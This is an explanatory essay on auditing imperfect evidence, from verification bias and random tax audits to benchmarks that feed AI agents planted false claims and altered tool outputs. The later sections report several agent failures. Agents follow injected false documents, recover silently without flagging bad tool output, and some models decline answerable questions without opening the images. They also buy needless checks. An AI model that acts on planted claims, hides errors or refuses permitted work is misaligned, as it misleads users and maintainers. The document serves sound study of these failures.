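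In the first year, communities in the programme each lost an estimated 8.4 fewer hectares of forest than the others (95% confidence interval, 19.4 fewer to 2.6 more). In the second year, the estimated reduction was 3.3 hectares (interval, 13.6 fewer to 7.0 more). The results suggest the programme helped, especially in the first year, but both intervals include no effect. The estimated reductions were largest in the communities under the greatest threat, where patrols had the most forest to save.

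The trial tested alerts, training and payments together, so it can't show how much the alerts contributed. Regular paid patrols might have deterred some clearing even without satellite information. To measure the alerts' effect, a trial would need a third group of communities with the same training and pay but no alerts.

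## Why checking only suspicious cases misleads

The forest agent visits flagged parcels, because those visits are worth their cost, and pays for the others without a visit. After a year it has a long record of inspections, but it can't use that record to learn how often the satellite misses a clearing, because it inspected only flagged parcels.

Suppose the agent knows that the satellite's false alarm rate is 5%, but knows neither how many parcels owners have cleared nor the satellite's sensitivity. Two very different situations would give it almost the same record:

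| Per 1,000 parcels | Sensitivity 50%, 10% cleared | Sensitivity 80%, 6.25% cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 97 |
| Flagged and cleared | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged but intact | 45 | 47 |
| Cleared but not flagged | 50 | 12.5 |
| Average loss from paying for an unflagged parcel | €552 | €138 |

The agent sees only the first three rows. About half of its visits find clearing whether the sensitivity is 50% or 80%, but a 400-euro visit to an unflagged parcel is worth its cost at 50% and not at 80%.

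More visits to flagged parcels barely help. The small difference in false alarms would stand out from chance only after the agent had followed up the flags on about 50,000 parcels. If the false alarm rate in the right-hand column were 4.8% instead of 5%, the two records would be identical however long the agent waited. An agent that repeats only the tool calls whose output looks odd has the same problem, because it would never record outputs like the ones Kraishan altered, which had the right format but a wrong number.

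### What a random audit can reveal

Only visits to unflagged parcels can fill in the missing row. In a random audit, the agent checks randomly chosen cases, including ones that look fine. Suppose it visits 100 unflagged parcels for 40,000 euros. The table shows the probability of each result.

| Cleared parcels found | If sensitivity is 50% | If sensitivity is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 25% |
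| 1 | 2% | 35% |
| 2 | 6% | 24% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 or more | 65% | 1% |

If the agent starts out thinking both situations are equally likely, finding exactly five cleared parcels makes it about 95% sure that the sensitivity is 50%. Finding one makes it about 95% sure of the other situation, and finding three leaves the two equally likely.

A real agent is worse off, because the sensitivity could have any value. Visits to unflagged parcels are worthwhile if owners have cleared more than 4% of them. If an audit of 100 unflagged parcels finds five clearings, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the agent still can't tell whether the visits are worthwhile. The interval excludes 4% only if the audit finds no clearings or at least nine. With a sensitivity of 50%, the chance of finding nine or more is about 10%.

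Showing that a true rate of 5.5% is above 4% would typically take about 860 visits. The agent doesn't need that much certainty, because it has to choose anyway, and the wrong choice costs little per parcel when the true rate is close to 4%.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level is above some threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men with lower levels.

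A hypothetical cancer scan illustrates the effect. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 40 patients represent all 400 with a normal scan, so the scan missed about 50 cancers in that group, not five.

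Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Let n₁ be the number of patients with an abnormal result and d₁ the share of biopsies among them that find disease, and let n₀ and d₀ be the same figures for patients with a normal result. Then

corrected sensitivity = n₁d₁ / (n₁d₁ + n₀d₀)

= (100 × 50/75) / (100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40) ≈ 57%

The scan's false alarm rate changes just as much, from 42% to 9%. Mapmakers use the same weighting when they sample some classes more densely than others.

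An agent that visits only flagged parcels would calculate a sensitivity of 100%, since the satellite flagged every clearing the agent knows about. Suppose the agent then audits 100 of the 905 unflagged parcels and finds five clearings. Adding these to the 50 known ones without weighting gives 91%. Counting each of the five as 9.05 clearings, because each audited parcel represents 9.05 unflagged ones, gives 52%, close to the true 50%.

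The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. They calculate that a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, 10% received the gold-standard test, mostly those with high scores. Estimates of AUROC for the test being evaluated were about as imprecise as in a fully verified study of 100 patients.

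The correction also assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked. If the agent visits unflagged parcels after complaints from neighbours, it will find more clearing than a random audit would, and scaling up those results overstates the misses. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that such outside information also distorts the *predictive values* (the shares of positive and negative results that are right), which are unbiased when the test result alone decides who gets checked. So the forest agent can learn from its record how often a flag is right, and the record is misleading only about the rest.

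Flagged and unflagged cases should also get equally good checks. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better than it is. An agent that sends inspectors to flagged parcels and drones to unflagged ones would make this mistake.

### Learning when only some choices bring feedback

Verification bias concerns an agent measuring a fixed signal. An agent that learns from its own checks has a further problem, because its mistakes affect what it sees next. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, introduced a model in which a learner accepts or rejects each item in a sequence and finds out the right answer only when it accepts, just as someone who throws an apple away never learns whether it was good. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in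 *Apple Tasting*, mention spam filters, which rarely get feedback on blocked messages because users don't check them.

In the forest example, a visit corresponds to a taste. Suppose owners have cleared every parcel in exactly one of many valleys, and the agent doesn't know which. If it learned the truth about every parcel, it would make only one mistake, because the first cleared parcel would identify the valley. But if it visits only parcels it already suspects, it may never visit that valley and so keep paying for every cleared parcel there.

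The remedy is to visit unsuspected parcels at random, each with probability q. Over T parcels, the agent makes at most qT wasted visits on average, and it misses up to about 1/q clearings before it finds the first. The sum of these mistakes is smallest when q = 1/√T, which gives at most about 2√T. For 10,000 parcels, the agent would visit 1% at random and make up to 200 mistakes. This calculation counts a wasted visit and a wrongful payment as equally bad. If a visit costs 400 euros and a wrongful payment costs 10,000, the best rate is 5%.

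Raman and colleagues prove that this growth is typical. They assume that one of the learner's candidate rules is always right, and show that the best learner's number of mistakes then either stays bounded, grows with √T, or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback, growth with √T never occurs. Partial feedback can also be harmless. If owners had cleared every valley except one, the agent could visit them all and would make a single mistake, in the intact valley.

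*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner can do without random choices, though its number of mistakes then grows slightly faster. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses the order of the cases, as an agent could if it had a complete list of parcels.

The forest agent has more freedom than an apple taster, since it can visit a parcel it intends to pay for. Its situation is closer to *label-efficient prediction*, which Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) analyse in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*. Their forecaster sees the true outcome only if it requests it, and the number of requests is limited. In the worst case, its excess mistakes fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of requests, so halving them takes four times as many requests.

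### Combining many cheap signals with a few checks

A random audit wastes information if the agent looks only at the parcels it visited, because it also has a satellite reading for all the others. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older survey techniques, uses both. The agent averages the cheap predictions over all N unchecked cases, then subtracts their average error on n randomly chosen cases that it has checked:

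estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

f(X) is the prediction, 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, and Y is the truth. Suppose the satellite flags 12.5% of 100,000 parcels. Inspectors visit 400 of the 100,000 parcels, chosen at random, and find that owners have cleared 40 of the 400. The satellite flagged 50 of the same 400, so the flags overstate clearing by 10 parcels in 400, or 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 12.5% gives an estimate that 10% of all parcels have been cleared.

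The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, but good predictions make it more precise. With 80% sensitivity, the 95% margin in this example is 2.5 points, versus 2.9 from inspections alone. With 50% sensitivity, the satellite's errors vary slightly more than the truth, so its predictions make the estimate less precise. The agent can avoid this by multiplying every prediction by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ guarantees it is at least as precise as using the checks alone. In the forest example with 50% sensitivity, the best λ is about 0.47, and the agent then needs about a fifth fewer visits than without the satellite.

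Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the method on forest loss in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015, using 1,596 parcels that people had labelled with their true state, largely through field visits. The method needed 21 of these labels to show that there had been any deforestation, compared with 35 for the standard method. Treating the satellite predictions as the truth gave a narrow confidence interval that didn't contain the right answer. Across six applications, the method needed between 15% and 60% fewer labels than the standard method.

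The checks don't have to be equally probable for every case. In Zrnic and Candès (2024), *Active Statistical Inference*, the agent checks case i with a probability π(Xᵢ) that it chooses, and corrects for that choice:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ξᵢ / π(Xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of all cases, and ξᵢ is 1 if the agent checks the case and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent visits one in ten unflagged parcels, it counts each clearing it finds there ten times. The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. With 50% sensitivity and 10% of parcels cleared, the agent should visit flagged parcels at about three times the rate of unflagged ones. About three quarters of all visits would still go to unflagged parcels because there are so many more of them.

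The agent has to estimate where the errors are, and it can be confidently wrong. If it gives a parcel a 0.1% chance of a visit and the visit finds clearing, that parcel counts as 1,000 parcels and dominates the estimate. Zrnic and Candès therefore make some of the checks uniformly at random. In a survey on Joe Biden's political messaging, their method needed over 85% fewer responses than a standard estimate and about 25% fewer than uniform random checks combined with predictions. When they trained the prediction model on only ten examples, choosing cases by its uncertainty could do worse than choosing them uniformly at random. Updating the model after every 100 responses fixed this.

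#### How often to buy the expensive rating

These methods take the number of checks as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many to buy. Their application is rating the answers of AI models, where a cheap automatic rater can stand in for a person or a stronger model. Suppose a cheap rating costs c and an expensive one C, the expensive ratings have variance V, and the cheap rating's average squared error is M. If every case has the same chance of an expensive rating, the best chance is

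p = √( (c / C) × M / (V − M) )

as long as M is less than V × C / (C + c). Above that, the cheap rater is too inaccurate to be worth using, and every case should get the expensive rating. For example, if a human rating costs 1 euro and an automatic one 1 cent, with V = 0.25 and M = 0.1, people should rate about 8% of the answers. This gives the same precision as human ratings alone at about half the cost.

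In tests on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, choosing which cases got the expensive rating cut the budget needed for a given precision to about 40% of the usual amount. On a selection of especially easy and hard cases, it cut the budget to about 50%. But the expensive rater was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the researchers had set the checking rates using data from other model comparisons. Without such data, they first collected expensive ratings for 200 cases, and the gains were smaller.

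Another test did use human ratings, of whether answers were correct and supported by a cited document. Choosing cases by the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty was hardly better in that test than checking random cases at a fixed rate, because the estimates varied little between cases. Random checking at a fixed rate beat using only expensive ratings in all the paper's experiments, so an agent with poor knowledge of its own errors can still benefit from random checks.

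### When the source can gain by misreporting

Unlike a satellite, a landowner who reports that the forest is still standing has a stake in the payment. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies signals from people with such a stake. Two parties sign a contract before one of them receives an uncertain income. Only the recipient will know how large it is, unless a costly audit reveals it.

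Townsend shows that, under certain assumptions, the best contract audits only reports of low income if each report must either always or never lead to an audit. All other reports lead to the same fixed payment. This resembles a loan, where the borrower either repays a fixed sum or defaults and is audited. Auditing only defaults is enough, because a borrower can't gain by falsely claiming to be able to repay.

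In the forest programme, participants can profit by falsely reporting that the forest is intact, so the reports that most need an audit are the ones that look fine.

Townsend also shows that auditing at random can be better than always auditing a suspicious report. If a liar who gets caught loses enough, a moderate chance of an audit is enough to deter lying, and the parties save the cost of the other audits. Suppose an owner who has cleared the forest can get 10,000 euros by lying, and pays a fine F if caught. If the agent audits a share q of reports, lying doesn't pay on average when

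q ≥ 10,000 / (10,000 + F)

Without a fine, the agent has to audit every report, at an average cost of 400 euros per report. With a fine of 10,000 euros it has to audit only half of them, and with a fine of 90,000 euros only a tenth, which lowers the average cost to 40 euros per report.

Owners may be unable to pay very large fines, and inspectors' mistakes expose honest owners to them. If inspectors wrongly report clearing on 5% of intact parcels and the fine is 90,000 euros, an honest owner with a 10% chance of being audited loses an average of 450 euros in undeserved fines.

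Owners also have to believe that the audits will continue. If the audits deter everybody, the agent will find nothing, and if it values each visit separately, it will conclude that visits are a waste and stop them. Owners can then clear their forest without fear of an audit. To keep the deterrent, the agent has to commit to an audit rate in advance, even though no single visit seems worth its cost.

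### Whether random audits waste money

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, alongside other audits that target returns likely to understate the tax due. Critics have said for years that the random audits spend money on returns that are probably fine, burden compliant taxpayers and ignore known problem areas. But the agency uses them to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, some 441 billion dollars a year by one recent estimate, and to train the model that picks returns for targeted audits.

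The researchers used data from random audits between 2006 and 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave substantially biased estimates of total underpayment. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but wasn't guaranteed to remove it. The researchers also designed a method that picks returns at random but gives riskier ones a higher chance of being picked. It recovered about as much money as the other methods and gave unbiased estimates, although these varied more from sample to sample.

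Whether an audit is worth paying for depends on how many later decisions the agent will base on it. Suppose the forest agent considers 50% and 80% sensitivity equally likely, as in the two situations at the start. Auditing 100 unflagged parcels costs 40,000 euros and prevents about 34,500 euros in wrongful payments on average, so the net cost is about 5,500 euros. If the agent then visits the remaining unflagged parcels only if the audit found at least four clearings, it saves an average of 55 euros on each remaining parcel. The audit so pays for itself once the agent has used the result to decide about roughly 100 other unflagged parcels.

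If the agent is already 90% sure that the sensitivity is 80%, the audit prevents fewer wrongful payments and is less likely to change what the agent does. The agent then needs about 3,200 other parcels to justify the same audit. A small programme with good evidence about its satellite can reasonably skip the audit, while a programme with tens of thousands of parcels should pay for it and repeat it when conditions change. These figures leave out the time an inspection takes from an honest owner. If that time is worth 100 euros per visit, the net price of the audit in the first case rises from 5,500 to 15,500 euros. Later visits also cost more, so the agent should make them only after finding at least five clearings. The audit's result then saves about 15 euros per parcel instead of 55, and the agent needs about 1,000 other parcels, instead of 100, to justify the audit.

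## What experiments show about agents that face doubtful evidence

Unlike the forest agent, which has an error rate for its satellite, an agent built on a language model usually has no such figure for its sources. It has to detect on its own that a search result or tool output is doubtful before it can decide whether a check is worthwhile. Several research groups have tested whether agents do this by giving them false evidence and a way to find out that it is false.

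### False claims next to a way to check them

The false payment notice described earlier comes from EnvTrustBench, a benchmark by Sheng and colleagues. It covers 11 software and office workflows, such as choosing which backup to restore. In each, the agent meets a false claim that points to the wrong action, but it could find the right one by checking current records. An AI system wrote a case for each workflow, and the researchers ran it five times with each of 14 combinations of a model and a *scaffold*, the software through which a model uses tools. The AI system then wrote the next case using a summary of the results. Five rounds produced 55 cases and 3,850 runs, and the agent followed the false claim in 83.3% of the runs. Because this feedback can steer the AI system towards claims that fool agents, the rate is a poor guide to how often agents fail in everyday work.

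Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the false path least often, in 55.3% of runs on average, and OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro took it most often, in 96.4%. (The project's own ranking, EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale*, gives averages that differ by up to five points for some combinations.) Even the best combination's results varied widely between workflows. It took the false path in all 25 runs on two of them and in none of its 25 runs on another, where the agent had to decide whether a database migration could go ahead. In the migration run that the researchers examined closely, the agent read a helper program it had downloaded before running it, saw that the program would overwrite the decision, and looked up the current records first.

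How often an agent takes the false path also depends on the scaffold. Qwen3.6-Plus took it in 67.3% of runs in Codex and 89.5% in OpenClaw. The researchers also read the source code of four open scaffolds. All four can block a risky action, such as writing to a file, until it is approved, but none can force the agent to confirm a claim before relying on it. The safeguard therefore applies only after the agent has accepted the false claim.

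### Why agents in another experiment recovered

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that agents were much more robust. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, then let the agent continue with accurate tool outputs. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged.

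GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Both are older than the models in EnvTrustBench, so the contrast can't be due to better models.

Part of the explanation is how the researchers chose their cases. One group kept only tasks that the agent had already solved, while the other refined its cases based on how agents behaved.

The experiments also differed in what the agents had to do. In the HotpotQA runs, every tool call after the altered output returned unaltered results, so an agent could come across contrary evidence without looking for it. In EnvTrustBench, an agent had to decide to look for such evidence, which is harder than using it when it turns up.

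A third possibility is that the models already knew some of the answers. A model may remember a fact from Wikipedia, but it can't remember which address a fictitious company's server accepts. *ToolGate* (2026) gives some idea of how much an agent's own evidence protects it from wrong tool output. It studied agents that use tools to answer questions about images, and picked out 309 calls in which the tool was wrong and the agent would have answered correctly without it. The wrong output overturned the right answer in 43 of them (13.9%). *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that the same willingness to revise that helps when a belief is weak can also make a model abandon a strong, correct one.

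The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes.

The agents also noticed the problem less often than the 87.5% suggests. In 54.8% of the judged runs (nearly two thirds of the recoveries), the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that any earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant results, but they usually missed wrong ones that read well. A silent recovery is enough for the person who asked, but it doesn't help whoever maintains the tool, and the next agent may get the same wrong output with nothing to contradict it.

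### When a direct answer ends the search

*DRNoise* (2026) isolates the effect of a false claim better, because agents get each of its 100 questions twice and only one document changes. One question asks which supplier both held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The second version of the question adds a short trade review that names a different supplier.

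The table shows percentages, averaged over three runs. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the false document.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |

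These drops of 66 to 88 percentage points are about as large as the failures in EnvTrustBench, and here nobody tuned the cases against the agents' earlier runs. But the agents almost always found the false document, and they wouldn't find most false pages on the open web so reliably. The test didn't include the newest models from late 2026.

The agents stopped searching too soon. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches without the false document and 4.5 with it. The share of runs where it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%, although it found at least one true record in every run.

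*DRNoise* includes a simple model of this. Suppose it takes m more searches to refute the false claim, and before each one the agent stops with probability s and gives the false answer. Then

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If s is 0.3 and a refutation takes three searches, the agent gives the false answer 66% of the time. Allowing more searches doesn't help, because the agent stops on its own. This is the stopping problem from the earlier sections, except that the agent treats one direct statement as enough to cross the bound.

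Further tests with GPT-5.4 support this account. In the baseline run, it answered 12 of 100 questions correctly with the false document present. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, along with the false document, it answered 91 correctly. This suggests it can reconcile the evidence if someone else collects it. Missing evidence doesn't explain every error, though, because in two of the three runs the researchers read in detail, the agent had already seen evidence that refuted the false answer and gave that answer anyway.

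A general instruction to verify what the model found raised the score from 12 to 28. Two specific instructions, which told the model to treat summaries differently from underlying records, raised it to 64 and 67. Whoever wrote those instructions knew that the false claim would be in a summary, which a user would rarely know.

The agent also paid little attention to who was making the claim. Of the questions it could otherwise solve, it switched to the false answer on 84% when the source was a trade review, 83% when it was an official audit report, and still 54% when it was a hedged post by an anonymous forum user.

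### Errors that nobody planted

Tools also make errors that researchers did not introduce. In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,229 runs in which agents answered questions about satellite and aerial images. They looked for wrong *tool observations*, meaning judgements or measurements of things on the ground that disagreed with the reference answers although the tool had run normally. In one case, an agent needed the total area of the small vehicles in an image, and the tool returned 507 square metres instead of about 34 because it had counted a swimming pool.

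| Benchmark and model | Tasks that relied on tool observations | Of these, tasks with a wrong observation | Of these, tasks where the error reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench, GPT-5 | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| ThinkGeo, GPT-4o | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| TerraLogic, GPT-4o | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% |

The last column shows almost the reverse of the 87.5% recovery rate on Wikipedia questions. An agent can't recall the area of particular vehicles from memory, and the faulty tool stays in place after its first mistake. If the agent calls the tool again, the tool may well count the swimming pool again.

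Liu and colleagues then built an agent that checks each observation before using it. Every tool has to return a record of how it got its result, such as the outlines of the objects it counted, the thresholds it used and the number of usable pixels. A program first looks for missing fields, impossible values and repeated calls. A verifier then compares the result with the image and the record. The verifier is the same language model as the agent, but it doesn't see the agent's earlier reasoning. It can do one of three things:

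- *Accept* the observation, which then becomes available for the final answer.
- *Request* more evidence and state what is missing. The agent can make up to three further calls to supply it.
- *Reject* the observation and give a reason, so that the agent has to plan again.

The verifier is also given a score for how well that kind of tool call has worked before on that kind of task. If there were n past calls, and k of those calls were valid and came from tasks that ended in a right answer, the score is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Detecting objects for a counting task scores 0.93 and detecting changes between two images scores 0.32, so the verifier checks detected changes more strictly. These scores are crude reference data because they depend on whether the whole task ended in a right answer, so 0.32 is not the tool's accuracy.

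With GPT-5, the verifier raised accuracy on EarthBench from 64.9% to 66.9%, and adding the scores raised it to 68.1%. On TerraLogic, the two steps together raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.4%. The full system used about 17,400 more tokens per EarthBench question than the version without checks, an increase of 19%. That is about 540,000 tokens for each additional right answer, or roughly what the unchecked agent uses on six questions. The checks are therefore worth running if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than running six questions. Checking observations as they arrived also worked better than checking the agent's finished answer, a method that reached 66.9% and used 38% more tokens than the full system.

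Even with the checks, wrong observations reached the answer in 70% to 76% of affected tasks, compared with 93% to 97% without them. (The checks also change which errors occur, so each rate covers a different set of tasks.) One likely reason so many errors remained is that the verifier was built on the same model as the agent and misses some of the same errors. Across all three benchmarks, the verifier found fault with at least one observation in 569 tasks, but it rejected only 52 calls and otherwise asked for more evidence. In 520 tasks the agent then obtained an observation that the verifier accepted, and 47% of those tasks ended in a right answer.

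Sometimes no further evidence is available. For one test question, an agent had to find the average surface temperature of the Sahara from June to September 2018, and it noticed that the September images were missing. It correctly averaged the images it had, failed to fill the gap, and picked the nearest option, which was wrong. The sensible response would have been to say that the data were insufficient, but the rules of the test required an answer.

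### Declining too rarely and too often

In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models four decades of raw satellite data and asked 238 questions, three times each, about how the land had changed at 56 sites. For any question, the agent could answer that the evidence was insufficient, which was correct for 12 questions about periods with too few clear images. The table compares those 12 with 73 answerable questions that ask the agent to recognise something on the ground, such as burned land or a new settlement.

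| Model | Unanswerable questions declined (of 36 runs) | Answerable recognition questions declined (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash almost never declined to answer, even when it had no evidence to base an answer on. Its stated confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. On questions that required mapping a change from images, its accuracy was 26 points lower than on questions it could compute from the data, but its confidence was only three points lower.

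GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra had the opposite problem. They declined to answer in 46% to 67% of runs on the 41 recognition questions that needed a map, typically after two or three tool calls and mostly without opening an image. When they did answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. They may have answered only the easier questions, but many of the questions they declined could be answered. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on every attempt for nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra declined all three times.

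The first two rows show that a model can be cautious about unanswerable questions without this drawback. The three cautious models either answered or declined without first looking at the picture, which would have been an easy check.

#### Following a faulty satellite

*EarthRecord* also tests whether agents question an instrument. The researchers altered 22 records, mostly by scaling one satellite's readings from 2018 onwards by up to 20%. Nothing on the ground had changed, and data from other satellites in the same folder were enough to expose the fault, so agents could check the readings with very little extra work.

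In 200 cases, a model had answered the original question correctly all three times. After the alteration, the models got 107 of these (53.5%) wrong, and 91% of the changed answers moved in the direction of the fault. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed a random 5% of the clear images, only 12% of right answers became wrong.

Many of the answers that stayed right did so for other reasons. The model also gave some of them without any satellite data, and others were "no change", which a model can get right by default. Only 7.5% of the 200 cases had answers that stayed right and fell into neither group.

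The agents sometimes noticed the discrepancy but misinterpreted it. One question concerned a stable forest in northern Argentina, for which the researchers had lowered the greenness readings from NASA's Terra satellite. In one run, GPT-6 Sol noted that a second satellite, Aqua, showed no significant decline, yet it still answered that the forest had become less green. Across the failed runs in cases that turned wrong, the agent reported a break in the data in 21% of runs and attributed it to the instrument in 3.5%. In the other runs that mentioned a break, the agent blamed clearing, drought or a change in land use, or left the cause open.

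General ability offered limited protection. The eight models that scored above 75% on questions computable from the data still lost between 33% and 59% of their right answers. A forest-monitoring agent with the same weakness would report a surge in clearing when its satellite began to fail.

### Whether agents buy the right checks

In these experiments, nobody told the agent that its evidence was doubtful or what a check would cost. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) instead wrote 324 scenarios in which the prompt gives every probability and cost. In each scenario, a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner first or pay for a backup. Because the probabilities and costs are known, the researchers could compute the best choice at each point by dynamic programming, as in the earlier examples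 with drones and inspectors.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in between 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) and 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of scenarios. So at least one model can do this kind of calculation almost perfectly when someone sets out the problem for it.

The others mostly erred by testing too much. In 74 scenarios, the model could test one of two partners before the work began, and in 32 of these no test was worth its price. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of the 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Together, all the models bought 108 unnecessary tests. Of these, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions, as with the drone pass over an unflagged parcel. The rest had some value, but less than they cost. In one scenario, a test priced at 0.30 reduced the expected later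 loss by 0.046, and six of the seven models bought it.

Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in eight of the other 42 scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B in five.

This seems surprising given EnvTrustBench and *EarthRecord*, where agents did not run useful checks. The models are mostly different, but another likely reason is that Chu and Huang's prompts list the test as an option. One of their comparisons supports this. In 15 scenarios, the best first move has a slightly higher immediate cost but reveals how reliable a partner is. For example, a model planning a delivery can reserve the routes that two advisers suggest, for an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, for 1.860. If it reserves both, it learns only whether at least one route worked, but relying on one adviser shows it whether that adviser was right. This information lowers the expected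 total cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the informative choice in all 15 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving in 14, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 15. Seven of these scenarios have a counterpart in which the model can buy the information as a separate audit, and Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven. It bought information that was explicitly offered as such, but failed to identify an ordinary choice as a source of the same information.

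An agent can also respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose the wrong action. In a scenario about contracts, the best policy is to keep the basic contract if the partner has succeeded and switch to one that pays for performance if the partner has failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 both became more cautious after a failure. But they chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective, guaranteed contract after a failure, so they paid for too much protection in both cases.

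In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far, but this helped little. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Many of their errors must therefore come from how they use probabilities to make decisions.

Checking often doesn't show that a model is careful with what it finds. In *The Web Tool Trap*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) used 1,500 questions to measure how often ten models from 2024 and 2025 searched the web unnecessarily and how much of the false content they retrieved they then adopted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rates, searching unnecessarily for 24.8% of the questions and adopting 28.0% of the false content. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest, 52.9% and 67.7%, and the other models ranked in nearly the same order on both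 measures.

### Asking a person

Some facts aren't in any file or database, and the agent can get them only by asking. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and removed three to five essential details from each or made them vague. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies a missing detail when asked about it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

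Unlike the models in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, an agent here must first discover that something is missing, and it usually can't do that just by reading the task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description.

The benchmark scores the questions in two ways. *Precision* is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Their harmonic mean is the Ask-F1 score:

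Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The formula penalises asking too few questions and asking too many, but it doesn't account for the stakes, because a needless question lowers the score by the same amount whether the gap could destroy a database or cause a trivial formatting error.

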